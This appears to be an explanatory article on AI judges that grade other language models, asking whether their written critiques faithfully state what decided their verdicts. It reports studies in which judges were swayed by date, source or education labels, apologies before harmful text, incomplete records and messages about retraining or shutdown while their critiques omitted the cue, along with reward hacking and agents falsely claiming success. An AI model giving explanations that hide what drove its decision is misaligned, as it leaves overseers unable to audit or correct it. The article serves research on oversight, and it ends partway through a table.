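# Unfaithful critiques from AI judges and their effects on oversight and reward

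## AI judges, their written critiques and what makes a critique faithful

An AI judge is a language model that grades the outputs of other language models. Developers turned to AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many of the tasks people give language models, such as writing a summary or a short story or giving advice about a rash, have no answer key that a simple program could check. Along with its verdict, which is a score or a choice, a judge usually writes a critique that gives its reasons in a few sentences or paragraphs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the practice, named scalability and explainability as its two benefits, and the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) adds that explanations help users understand and trust the results. That trust is deserved only if the critique states what the verdict was based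 on. A critique that omits or misstates this is unfaithful.

### What a judge takes in and gives out

A judge receives a task, one or more answers to it, and instructions about what makes an answer good. Some developers have it score one answer at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a sample prompt in which the judge must reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Other developers show the judge two answers and ask which is better. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judge models return only the number of the chosen answer and a concise reason. Developers can add material to either format, such as a reference answer for factual questions on which the judge may be unreliable, or a rubric. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026)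 describes a rubric setup in which the judge rules true or false on each criterion and a program combines the weighted rulings into one score.

A judge can give one answer a higher score than another when it sees each alone, yet prefer the other when it compares them directly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests this is probably because judges apply a poorly calibrated scale when they have nothing to compare an answer with. Comparing every pair takes more computation, since eight answers to one question need eight scores but make 28 pairs. For this reason Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, mainly had their judges score single answers when they trained models on the results.

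Developers use a judge's verdicts both to measure models, for example by ranking them on a benchmark or choosing between two versions of a product, and to train them. The terms used in training come from reinforcement learning. The model being trained is the *policy*. It writes several answers to the same question, and the judge scores them. The score serves as the *reward*, so the training procedure adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a mathematics problem, developers can often get the reward by checking the result automatically. Essays and advice cannot be checked this way, so a judge scores them instead. A judge that writes reasons and whose verdict serves as the reward is called a *generative reward model*.

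The reward is only a proxy for quality. If a judge gives extra marks for a confident tone, the policy will drift toward a confident tone whether or not its answers improve, because training optimizes only the score. This is *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises without the policy getting better at the intended task. It can happen without any intent to deceive. Liu and colleagues observed a simple case with judges that gave scores without reasoning first. The training judge's scores kept rising, while a stronger judge that was not used to train the policies began to give them lower scores.

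### The order of output

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on what came before it. A judge's written critique can therefore affect its verdict only if the judge writes the critique first.

A critique written after the verdict cannot have influenced it, though it may still accurately describe how the judge reached it. When the critique comes first, the verdict can depend on it but does not have to, because the outcome may already be determined when the judge starts writing. The order also affects the score. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), a version of GPT-4 graded sets of dialogues and gave an average score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first, compared with 3.26 when it wrote the score first. The reasons were similar in both cases, so someone who read only the reasons would have seen little sign that the scores differed.

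Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges reach better verdicts when they have to give their reasons first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested judges that were forbidden to explain themselves before the verdict. Results generally got worse on the easier of two test sets. On the harder set, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. Zhang and colleagues compared critique first, verdict first and verdict alone by training small models on the resulting scores for medical and scientific questions. Verdict first produced the best trained model in 12 of 16 settings. They tentatively suggest that an inaccurate critique can lead a weak judge to a wrong verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques also supported their verdicts more often when the verdict came first. This is to be expected when a model writes its critique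 after seeing the verdict, and it doesn't show how the judge reached that verdict.

AI judges sometimes change their verdict partway through a response. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found judges that opened with one choice and reasoned their way to the other, on up to 5.5% of pairs depending on the model. Reading only the opening letter is a common shortcut that takes little compute, but it gives the wrong verdict in those cases.

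A third arrangement, now common, is the *reasoning judge*, which works through a long chain of reasoning before writing a short critique and a verdict. The long reasoning allows the judge to count words, check a calculation or reconsider a first impression. It also leaves two texts to check for faithfulness, and the reader may see only the short one. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trace the path from a model's internal computation to its raw reasoning, then to a processed summary, and finally to the explanation on a user's screen. Each step can lose or distort information. A summary may, for instance, drop the hedging and backtracking and so sound more certain than the reasoning did. Their experiments cover only the internal computation and the raw reasoning, so their argument about the later steps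 is conceptual, but it applies directly to a judge whose three-sentence critique condenses several pages of reasoning.

### What makes a critique faithful

A critique is faithful if it accurately describes what the judge's verdict depended on. If it attributes the verdict to X, then changing X should tend to change the verdict, while changing something it describes as irrelevant should not. A critique that lists the reasons for a verdict also implies that anything it omits did not matter much, so leaving out an important factor can make it unfaithful.

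In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short description. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If the explanations had been faithful, the model would have kept choosing the 26-year-old, who was now a man. Instead, it chose the woman 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender. Each explanation was plausible on its own, and the problem showed only when the results from before and after the swap were compared.

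The definition says "tend to" because a verdict may have two sufficient grounds, so that removing either one leaves it standing, and because a change may shift the odds without reversing the outcome. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a test which looks only for reversals would count a move from 49% to 51% and ignore one from 1% to 49%. They also note that a model could pass a test for omissions by repeating its entire input as the explanation, whereas a useful explanation has to name what mattered and leave out what did not. They therefore measure the correlation between how far an inserted word moved the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned that word.

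On the same measure, whether explanations scored higher before or after the answer depended on the task. With the largest Llama 2 model, explanations written after the answer scored higher when the task was deciding whether one sentence follows from another (0.41 against 0.30). Explanations written before the answer scored higher when the task was spotting the sentence that defies common sense (0.24 against 0.17). Llama 2 is an old model, but the result is a reason not to assume that a critique is faithful just because it came before the verdict.

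Some definitions of faithfulness require more than others. Marioriyad and colleagues ask a faithful judge both to decide on the quality of the content alone and to report openly what drove the decision, but a judge can be impartial without being candid, or candid without being impartial. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) use a practical substitute. They change a label that should not matter and check that neither the verdict nor the explanation changes. A judge that was swayed by the label and admitted it would fail on both counts, even though its explanation would be faithful. Li and colleagues require the text to reflect the model's internal computation, which can't be established without access to the model's internals, whereas the counterfactual definition can be tested by editing the input and running the judge again.

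### One verdict, four critiques

A critique's faithfulness is easy to confuse with whether it is correct about the answer, resembles the reasons a human gave, or is consistent with the score beside it. An invented example helps to show the differences.

Suppose a user asks why the Earth has seasons, and a model replies in bullet points. The reply correctly names the tilt of the Earth's axis as the cause but gives the tilt as 32 degrees, when it is about 23. An AI judge scores the reply 8 out of 10. An experimenter then makes three separate edits to the original reply and runs the judge on each version. The score falls to 4 when the same sentences appear as an ordinary paragraph. It stays at 8 when the experimenter corrects the tilt, and also when the experimenter replaces the tilt with a false cause, the Earth's changing distance from the Sun. The judge's score therefore depended on the bullet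 points and very little on the astronomy. A human grader, who wrongly believes that distance from the Sun causes the seasons, gave the original reply a 3.

Here are four critiques that the judge might have printed beside its 8. Each has one of the properties and lacks the rest.

| Critique | Property it has | Why it lacks the others |
|---|---|---|
| "The bullet-point layout decided this score. As an explanation the reply is worthless and merits a 2." | Faithful | The reply gets the cause right, so it is not worthless. The human grader did not mention layout. The text argues for a 2 and the score is 8. |
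| "The reply puts the tilt at 32 degrees. The true figure is about 23, so readers will learn something false." | Correct | Fixing the figure did not move the score. The human grader missed the error. A lone complaint is no argument for an 8. |
| "The reply blames the tilt of the axis. Seasons come from our changing distance from the Sun." | Similar to the human's reasons | The claim is false. Swapping the cause did not move the score. The text argues for a low mark. |
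| "A vivid example from Australia makes the idea easy to grasp. Excellent work." | Consistent with the score | The reply contains no example. The layout set the score. The human grader wrote nothing of the kind. |

A judge that writes "8, because bullet points make a better answer" is faithful and consistent but wrong about what makes an answer good. The developer can at least see what to fix. The problem is harder to spot if the judge writes "The reply correctly explains the seasons by the tilt of the axis" but would have given an 8 without that explanation. This critique is unfaithful, even though it is true, fits a high score, and might have been written by a well-informed human. Comparing the critique with the reply won't reveal the problem, so someone has to change the reply and run the judge again.

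Researchers measure all four properties, but the names they use do not always make clear which one they mean. A good result on a test of consistency, similarity to human reasons or correctness does not show that a critique is faithful. Zhang and colleagues measured consistency by having a second model check whether critiques supported their verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured similarity to human reasons. They give an example of two judges that reached the same correct verdict, one with three of the human's four reasons and the other with none. Correctness can be hard to establish even when the right answer is available. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reference answer and another model's analysis of a possible security flaw, and the jury recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

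### From an aid to oversight to a doubtful witness

AI safety researchers first used model-written critiques to help human graders. People cannot easily supervise work that they cannot easily check, and this problem grows as models become more capable. To address it, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write critiques of summaries and showed eight at a time to human labelers who were looking for flaws. Labelers with this help found about 50% more flaws. When a summary's writer had planted a flaw to mislead, labelers caught it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The share of the labelers' own critiques that were valid barely changed.

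Those labelers needed critiques to be correct, and they could check this by looking for the flaw in the text. Why the model had raised the flaw did not matter. A judge's critique is harder to check because it is presented as an explanation of the judge's own verdict, and readers cannot confirm that explanation from the text under review. Saunders and colleagues had already noticed a related gap. Their models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at writing a critique that said what was wrong, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models.

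Turpin and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem of omission. According to Tapwal and colleagues, they showed that language models often relied on hidden cues in the prompt, left those cues out of their step-by-step reasoning, and gave other justifications. Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to models trained to reason at length, which seldom disclosed a hint even when it had clearly influenced the answer. Neither result was about judges, but a judge is also a language model that justifies its decisions in writing, and there is no obvious reason to think it is exempt.

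The finding has held up in newer models, with more detail about when it applies. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions of opinion and planted signs of what the user would like to hear. They asked for more than a mention of the cue: the reasoning had to record the decision to go along with it. All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the preference arrived through a tool, such as a retrieved email, than when it stood in the user's message. The drop ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool and message by 7 points at most. (An AI judge did the labeling here too. A second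 one reproduced the main findings but put the rates of disclosure higher.)

A model's explanations can carry real information about its habits and still leave out the factor that decided a particular case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model was asked to predict how another would respond to an altered question, and the second model's explanations improved the predictions for every model evaluated. However, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

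When a judge's critiques omit a feature that raises its scores, such as bullet points, they can mislead an auditor, meaning a person or model that checks whether the judge can be trusted. The auditor may read a hundred critiques about the tilt of the Earth's axis and conclude that the judge rewards sound astronomy. Meanwhile, a developer who uses the same judge's scores as a reward is training a policy to write bullet points. The critiques don't affect this training because the reward comes from the score alone, but a faithful critique would have revealed the problem to the developer.

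## Cues that change a verdict without appearing in the critique

Researchers have tested what judges' verdicts depend on by changing one thing at a time: labels for an answer's author or date, stock phrases inside the answer, a warning about what low scores will lead to, or an official record with gaps. Many judges changed their verdicts, some of them often. Where researchers also looked at the critiques, most did not mention the cue that had changed the verdict. The evidence varies in strength, and some of the most striking figures rest on weak measurements.

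### The cue-swap test

A *cue* is a feature that should not affect the verdict, such as a note about when someone wrote the answer. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, measured the effect of cues on judges that compare two answers. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The experimenter takes a question and two answers, and fixes the wording and order of both.
2. The experimenter adds a label for each answer to the prompt. In the test of dates, one label places Response 1 in 2025 and the other places Response 2 in 1950.
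3. The judge chooses an answer and gives a short reason.
4. The experimenter swaps the labels, so that Response 1 now carries the 1950 date, and runs the judge again.
5. The experimenter compares the two verdicts and searches both critiques for any mention of the date.

Only the fictitious labels change between the two prompts, so a judge that ignores them should choose the same answer both times. The answers stay in the same order because many judges favor whichever comes first, or whichever comes last. That preference is then present in both runs and doesn't affect the comparison.

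The test produces a *verdict shift rate*, which measures how much the verdicts change when the labels are swapped, and a *cue acknowledgment rate*, which is the share of critiques that mention the cue. Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of answers twice, once with the recent date on Response 1 and once with the dates swapped. It picks Response 1 in seven pairs the first time and four the second. The difference is three pairs out of ten, so the shift rate is 30%. If one of the judge's 20 critiques mentions the date, the acknowledgment rate is 5%.

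When a judge has a high shift rate, anyone can find the bias by reading its critiques if its acknowledgment rate is also high, but not if that rate is near zero.

### Six judges and six kinds of label

Marioriyad and colleagues tested six judges in their 2026 study, up from two in the 2025 paper, using 100 pairs from each of two datasets. ELI5 consists of Reddit users' answers to requests for simple explanations, and LitBench consists of short stories written in response to a prompt. The labels described the answer's source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown), its date, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

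The table gives some of the results. The shift is in percentage points and ignores direction.

| Judge | Dataset | Label | Shift | Critiques that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | Date | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | ELI5 | Date | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ELI5 | Date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | ELI5 | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | LitBench | Date | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | LitBench | Date | 31 | 0% |
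| Qwen3 235B | LitBench | Date | 29 | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | LitBench | Source (human or language model) | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | LitBench | Education | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | ELI5 | Ethnicity | 3 | 46% |

Date labels strongly affected almost every judge. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labeled 2025, and in 42 when it was labeled 1950. None of its 200 critiques mentioned a date. According to the 2025 paper, they praised qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted even more on the stories, by 71 points, and its critiques didn't mention the date either.

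Labels for education and source also shifted verdicts. GPT-4o preferred answers labeled "expert" to answers of unknown origin by 18 points, and answers labeled "human" by 7. Gender labels had little overall effect, with shifts ranging from 6 points toward answers with a female label to 4 points toward answers with a male one. No critique mentioned gender.

Gemma and Qwen referred to dates more often on ELI5, in about half of their critiques. Their verdicts still shifted as much as those of judges that never mentioned the date, but the references made the bias easy to find. An auditor could have noticed it by reading a few dozen critiques.

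The same two judges almost stopped mentioning dates when they compared stories, although the dates still shifted their verdicts by about 30 points. An auditor who saw Qwen name its cues on ELI5 would have been wrong to expect the same on LitBench. Whether a judge mentions a cue can depend on the task, so this needs testing on the kind of task the judge will be used for.

### Changed verdicts that cancel out

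Both papers define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap. Their tables instead report how often the judge picked the first answer under one labeling minus how often it picked that answer under the other. This is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel.

In the example with ten pairs, Response 1 won seven times and then four times. That 30-point drop could come from three changed verdicts, all toward the recent date, or from seven, with five toward the recent date and two away from it. For GPT-4o on ELI5, selection rates of 72% and 42% are compatible with anything from 30 to 86 changed verdicts out of 100.

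So 30 is a minimum, and the problem could be much larger. The ambiguity matters most where the net shift is close to zero. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges are effectively insensitive to gender labels on these tasks, but a judge that favored men on questions about engines and women on questions about babies could produce the same result. To tell such a judge from an insensitive one, someone would have to count the changed verdicts pair by pair.

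A net figure also has an advantage, because random changes tend to cancel too. Judges do not always repeat their verdicts, even on an identical prompt. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, ran 11 judges twice at temperature zero, a setting that should make output repeatable. GPT-4o changed 3.1% of its verdicts and GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7%, yet the overall win rates of the models they were judging moved by less than one point. A raw count of changed verdicts would have included this noise. Ideally, a study would report the net shift, the number of changed verdicts, and the number that change when the experimenter reruns the same prompt. Neither of the two cue-swap papers reports such a rerun.

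With 100 pairs, shifts of 30 or 71 points are far too large to be noise. Shifts of a few points are less certain, since six changed verdicts, all in the same direction, would only just pass the usual 5% significance test. On ELI5, GPT-4o preferred "human" answers to "language model" answers by 4 points in the 2025 paper and by 6 in the 2026 one. A preference this small is believable mainly because several judges show the same preference.

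### What a critique's silence shows

In both papers, the judge was prompted to give its choice before its reason, so the results apply only to critiques written after the judge has chosen. They don't show whether a judge that reasons first would be less swayed by the label or more likely to mention it.

The acknowledgment rate of zero may also partly reflect the wording of the prompt. It told the judge to consider correctness and clarity and to explain briefly why the chosen response was better, so a remark about clarity was a natural answer. The critique is still unfaithful, because it attributes to clarity a verdict that depended on a date. But the experimenters did not ask the judges directly whether the date had played a part, and some might have said yes.

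A mention of the label is also weak evidence that the label mattered. On ELI5, 46% of Qwen's critiques mentioned the author's ethnicity, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Gemma's critiques mentioned ethnicity 25% of the time, and its net shift was zero. Perhaps the label had no effect on most verdicts, or it moved some in each direction. The published figures don't show which, because the acknowledgment rate covers all critiques, including those for pairs where the verdict never changed. Counting mentions only where swapping the labels changed the verdict would be more informative. Even without that count, an acknowledgment rate near zero alongside a large shift is good evidence that critiques are unfaithful.

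It is not clear that a judge should ignore these labels. An explanation of genetics from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than one from 2025, and an expert is more likely to be right than a stranger. People rely on source labels too. The developer's choice to put the label in the prompt also suggests that it is relevant.

Some of the results fit this defense. Dates shifted the verdicts of five of the six judges less for stories than for explanations, as one would expect if the judges treated the date as a sign of accuracy, since stories do not go out of date the way explanations do. Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift on stories and Qwen's 74-point shift toward stories by "educated" authors are much harder to defend.

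However, the defense applies only to the verdict. If the date is good evidence, a faithful critique would cite it, as about half of Gemma's and Qwen's critiques did on ELI5. GPT-4o relied on the date but cited other things, so its critiques were unfaithful whether or not the date was reasonable to consider.

### Stock phrases inside the answer

A model under evaluation normally cannot attach a label to its own answer, but it can choose its words. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant studied how wording affects judges that compare the safety of two answers. They edited 2,303 pairs of answers to risky requests, on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. One edit added an apology and a refusal to the start of an answer and left the rest unchanged. In their example, a model says it is sorry but it can't respond, then writes the tweets about chemtrails that the user had asked for. The answer is as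 harmful as before. An apology is therefore a cleaner cue than a date, because it is plainly not evidence of safety when the harmful content follows it.

In one test, the judge compared an answer with the same answer preceded by the apology, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time, giving it a net win rate of 97%, and GPT-4o gave it 83%. Command R favored the version without the apology by a net 49%. Command R Plus, from the same developer, was close to neutral.

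In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to every answer from one of them. The effect was much smaller. That model's win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and by 13 with GPT-4o. The order of the answers had a larger effect on some judges, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

A cue has the most influence when little else separates the answers. GPT-4o's sensitivity to an apology was 83% in the test where the paired answers were otherwise similar and 13 points in the test where they differed more. The verdict shift rate therefore depends on the test items as well as the judge, so a 30-point shift in one study does not mean a stronger bias than a 13-point shift in another. An auditor who wants to know how a cue will affect real use has to test it on pairs that differ about as much as real ones do.

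Measuring how often a judge agrees with people, a common check among developers, does not reliably reveal such cues. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges with higher agreement were not consistently more robust. If most of the safe answers in a test set open with an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will agree with the human graders for the wrong reason. The researchers also took the majority vote of three judges, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. This panel was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected its verdicts.

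The study recorded the judges' verdicts but not their critiques, so it cannot show whether the judges would have mentioned the apology. It matters here because a policy could learn to write such apologies.

### Newer judges and an incomplete record

The judges in these studies are old. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku came out in 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them. But a newer model isn't necessarily less sensitive to labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred stories labeled "human" to those labeled "language model" by 22 points in the 2025 paper, compared with 7 points for its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in the 2026 paper.

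In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, the most detailed test of recent judges, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) use a different kind of cue. They asked four models to check whether an answer cited a document still in force. The documents were technical standards for the internet, which newer standards regularly replace. The judge saw the title, date and summary of both the old document and the new one, but neither summary stated outright that the new one replaced the old. It then returned a verdict and a list of findings, each with a reason from a fixed set, such as "replaced" or "content error".

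In some runs the judge also received a line from a record of which documents had replaced which. The researchers had deliberately removed half of the record's 48 entries. For the 24 missing entries, the line falsely stated that the old document was in force. As in the cue-swap test, the question, the answer and both documents stayed the same, and only one line of the prompt changed.

The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught. The last column comes from an extra run in which the judge could also report that the record and the documents conflicted.

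| Judge | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the damaged record | Missed with no finding at all | Caught with the record and a warning that it was incomplete | Reported a conflict when given the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 23 | 22 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 15 | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 24 | 5 | 3 |

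Every judge caught fewer errors with the record than without it. Gemini had made 23 correct findings from the evidence in the prompt, but with that evidence still there, adding one line made it approve 23 of the 24 answers. For nearly all the missed errors, the judge returned an empty list of findings. Someone reading Gemini's output would have seen a clean approval, with no sign that it depended on the record or that the documents contained evidence against the answer.

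The effect persisted without the false statement. When the line contained only the true statement that no replacement was on record, Gemini caught 6 errors, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude 11 and Gemma none. When the researchers repeated the main comparison with a different random half of the entries removed, all four judges again lost catches and gained none.

Trusting an official record is more reasonable than preferring a recent date. When the record was complete, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The record also stopped most of their false alarms about older documents that had been updated but were still valid. When the record was incomplete, warning the judges about this led three of them to catch most of the outdated citations they had been missing, but it also brought back the false alarms. Shah and colleagues take this to mean that the judges switched from relying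 on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing one against the other in each case.

In the extra run, which provided a way to report a conflict, Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 errors. Its earlier silence was therefore partly due to the form it had to fill in. The form does not explain the silence of the other three judges, which rarely or never reported a conflict even in the extra run. The prompt may also account for some of the silence in the cue-swap results, since it asked for a brief comment on correctness and clarity. Developers who want critiques to reveal what a verdict depended on should at least give the judge a place to report it, although that alone will not be enough for most judges.

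The study is small, covering 36 distinct missing entries over the two rounds, all from a single collection of documents. The extra run was added later, with no planned statistical test. Still, the drops for Gemini and Gemma are so large that the sample size is not a serious reason to doubt them.

Two other papers from 2026 also found cues that shift judges' verdicts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compared judges that saw only the text with judges that also saw a note about earlier attempts and the score they had received. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, judges moved toward the earlier score even when told to disregard it. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges, including GPT-5.2, that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Their verdicts depended far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. Wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections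 by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges. When an agent declares success after a failed attempt, that claim is also a cue, and current judges often fail to catch it.

### Judges that reason first

Most of these judges gave brief reasons, often after the verdict. A reasoning judge has more room to mention a cue, or to notice that it should not count. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether it does either.

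The researchers collected 1,520 responses, ranging from clearly safe to openly harmful, and asked three judges to label each one safe or unsafe. Each judge labeled every response four times, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The system prompt gave no background the first time. In each of the other three, it included a short paragraph that said either that models with low scores would be retrained, that they would be permanently shut down, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users. One judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, reasoned at length before each verdict, and the researchers could read that reasoning.

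The judges became more lenient, especially toward subtly harmful responses. On HarmBench, one of the three question sets, the retraining message lowered the share of these responses that Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 called unsafe from 38.7% to 32.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, the share fell from 33.1% to 26.0%. The paper's headline figure is DeepSeek-R1's larger drop of 9.8 points, from 33.1% to 23.3%, in response to the message about release to millions of users. The researchers had expected that message to make judges stricter.

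Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has given these models a general tendency to avoid conflict when the stakes seem high. A simpler explanation is that any added paragraph makes the judges more lenient, regardless of its content. The experiment did not include a neutral paragraph of similar length, which could have ruled this out. DeepSeek-R1 also ran at a temperature of 0.6, which adds randomness to its verdicts, and the researchers did not repeat the baseline to measure how much the verdicts varied without the added paragraph.

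The leniency was also less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports that 58 of 72 comparisons on two question sets, HarmBench and WildGuard, showed leniency or no change. In the paper's detailed tables, the share of unsafe verdicts fell in 46 of these comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The share fell in 30 of the 36 comparisons on HarmBench, but on WildGuard it fell in only 16 and rose in 13. Qwen2.5 became more lenient on WildGuard in only one of its 12 comparisons. The effect seems real for borderline responses on HarmBench, but it may not extend much further.

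The paper's most important claim for oversight is that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not acknowledge the message about consequences in any of 4,560 judgments, although the detailed tables account for only 3,460. The researchers checked for this by searching the reasoning for a short list of terms, such as "retrain", "shut down", "millions of users" and "consequence". The search can miss paraphrases. For example, it would not have found reasoning that a harsh verdict might be unfair to the developers.

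A count of exactly zero is also surprising because the list includes "production", "permanently" and "I need to be careful", which are ordinary expressions in a discussion of dangerous chemicals or illegal drugs. Thousands of pages of such reasoning ought to contain a few of them by accident. The result would be more convincing if the researchers had shown that the search worked, for example by planting an acknowledgment and checking that the search found it, and if a person had read a sample of the reasoning where the verdict changed.

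The direct evidence that reasoning first fails to solve the problem is therefore fairly thin, since it comes from one mid-sized model and a crude method of detection, but it agrees with what Gema and colleagues found for reasoning models outside judging. Reasoning might still improve verdicts, or be worth having for other reasons, even when it leaves out the cue that changed the verdict.

Longer reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best model it had tested before could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability grows as models get better at predicting text in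 their initial training, so it is likely to keep growing. Choosing the better of two short answers is usually much easier than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a judge with this ability could reach a verdict before it writes anything. Its pages of reasoning would then need the same cue-swap test as a two-sentence critique.

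## What happens to critiques when judges are trained only on verdicts

A judge that leaves the deciding cue out of its critique may have learned to do so in training. Developers commonly use *outcome-only training* for generative reward models: they give the judge pairs of answers that people have already compared, and reward it whenever it picks the answer people preferred. The judge writes a critique before its verdict, but only the verdict is rewarded. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, compared a judge's critiques before and after such training and found that they had become vaguer and more one-sided, and had less in common with the reasons people gave.

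### Why the reward does not reach the critique

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each pair of answers, the judge writes several complete responses, often eight. A response gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it does not. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, then makes every token of the above-average responses more likely and every token of the below-average ones less likely. It therefore reinforces a critique that contains a false claim as strongly as a careful one if both end in the correct verdict. If all eight verdicts are correct, every reward equals the average and the judge learns nothing from that pair, even if only one critique found the decisive error.

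Training only on final answers is less of a problem in mathematics, because a model seldom reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. A judge that compares two answers, however, will be right half the time by guessing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), right answers to mathematics problems almost never came with invalid solutions. On pairs of answers, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter model built for judging. In one example, a judge compared two accounts of the French Revolution, declared both factually correct, and chose the first for its structure. The human grader had chosen the same account because the other one contained historical errors.

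A critique counts as "flawed" here if it shared too few of its main arguments with a human's critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the critiques, including its own. The researchers checked this method on only 49 hand-labeled cases, and it was right in 92% of them. The percentages are rough, but the gap between mathematics and judging is too wide to be measurement error.

*Judging the Justification* (2026) states formally that the outcome reward depends only on how likely the judge is to give the correct verdict, so two judges with equal accuracy earn the same reward however different their reasons are. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a right verdict with the wrong reasons "spurious correctness" and report that the quality of a judge's reasoning predicts how well the judge works as a source of reward.

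Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict on 80 of 100 pairs by checking every claim, and on 78 by favoring the more polished answer. If each correct verdict earns one point, abandoning the checks lowers its average reward by only 0.02 points per pair. The reward includes nothing for the extra work of checking, and it doesn't discourage the judge from describing its choice in whatever words are easiest to produce.

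### Matching a judge's reasons to a human's

To score the reasons judges give for their verdicts, Wang and colleagues of the Qwen team started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared two answers and explained their preferences in free text. GPT-5 split each explanation into single points, dropped vague remarks and merged duplicates. The researchers kept the 1,000 cases with three to seven points, inspected 93 of them by hand and found no problems in those.

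The judge under test then lists its own reasons, in order of importance, before giving its verdict. Every judge must give the same number of reasons, such as five, so a longer list can't give one an advantage. Another model compares each human reason with each of the judge's and scores the match from 0 (absent, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (the same point with the same evidence). Each reason can be matched only once, so a judge can't match several human reasons with a single broad one.

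The score, which the paper calls *rationale consistency*, is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovered:

Rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (Sₖ / Hₖ)

N is the number of cases, Hₖ is the number of human reasons in case k, and Sₖ is the highest total match score that one-to-one matching allows in that case.

In one example from the paper, a user asked for ads for a product called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and a "count limit" of 100. Answer A offered four ads with hashtags. Answer B offered three ads with emoji, under a heading that described them as fewer than 100 characters. The human experts preferred B, as did OpenAI's o3-mini and o3.

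| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product; B does | Missed | Matched |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit these ads | Missed | Missed |
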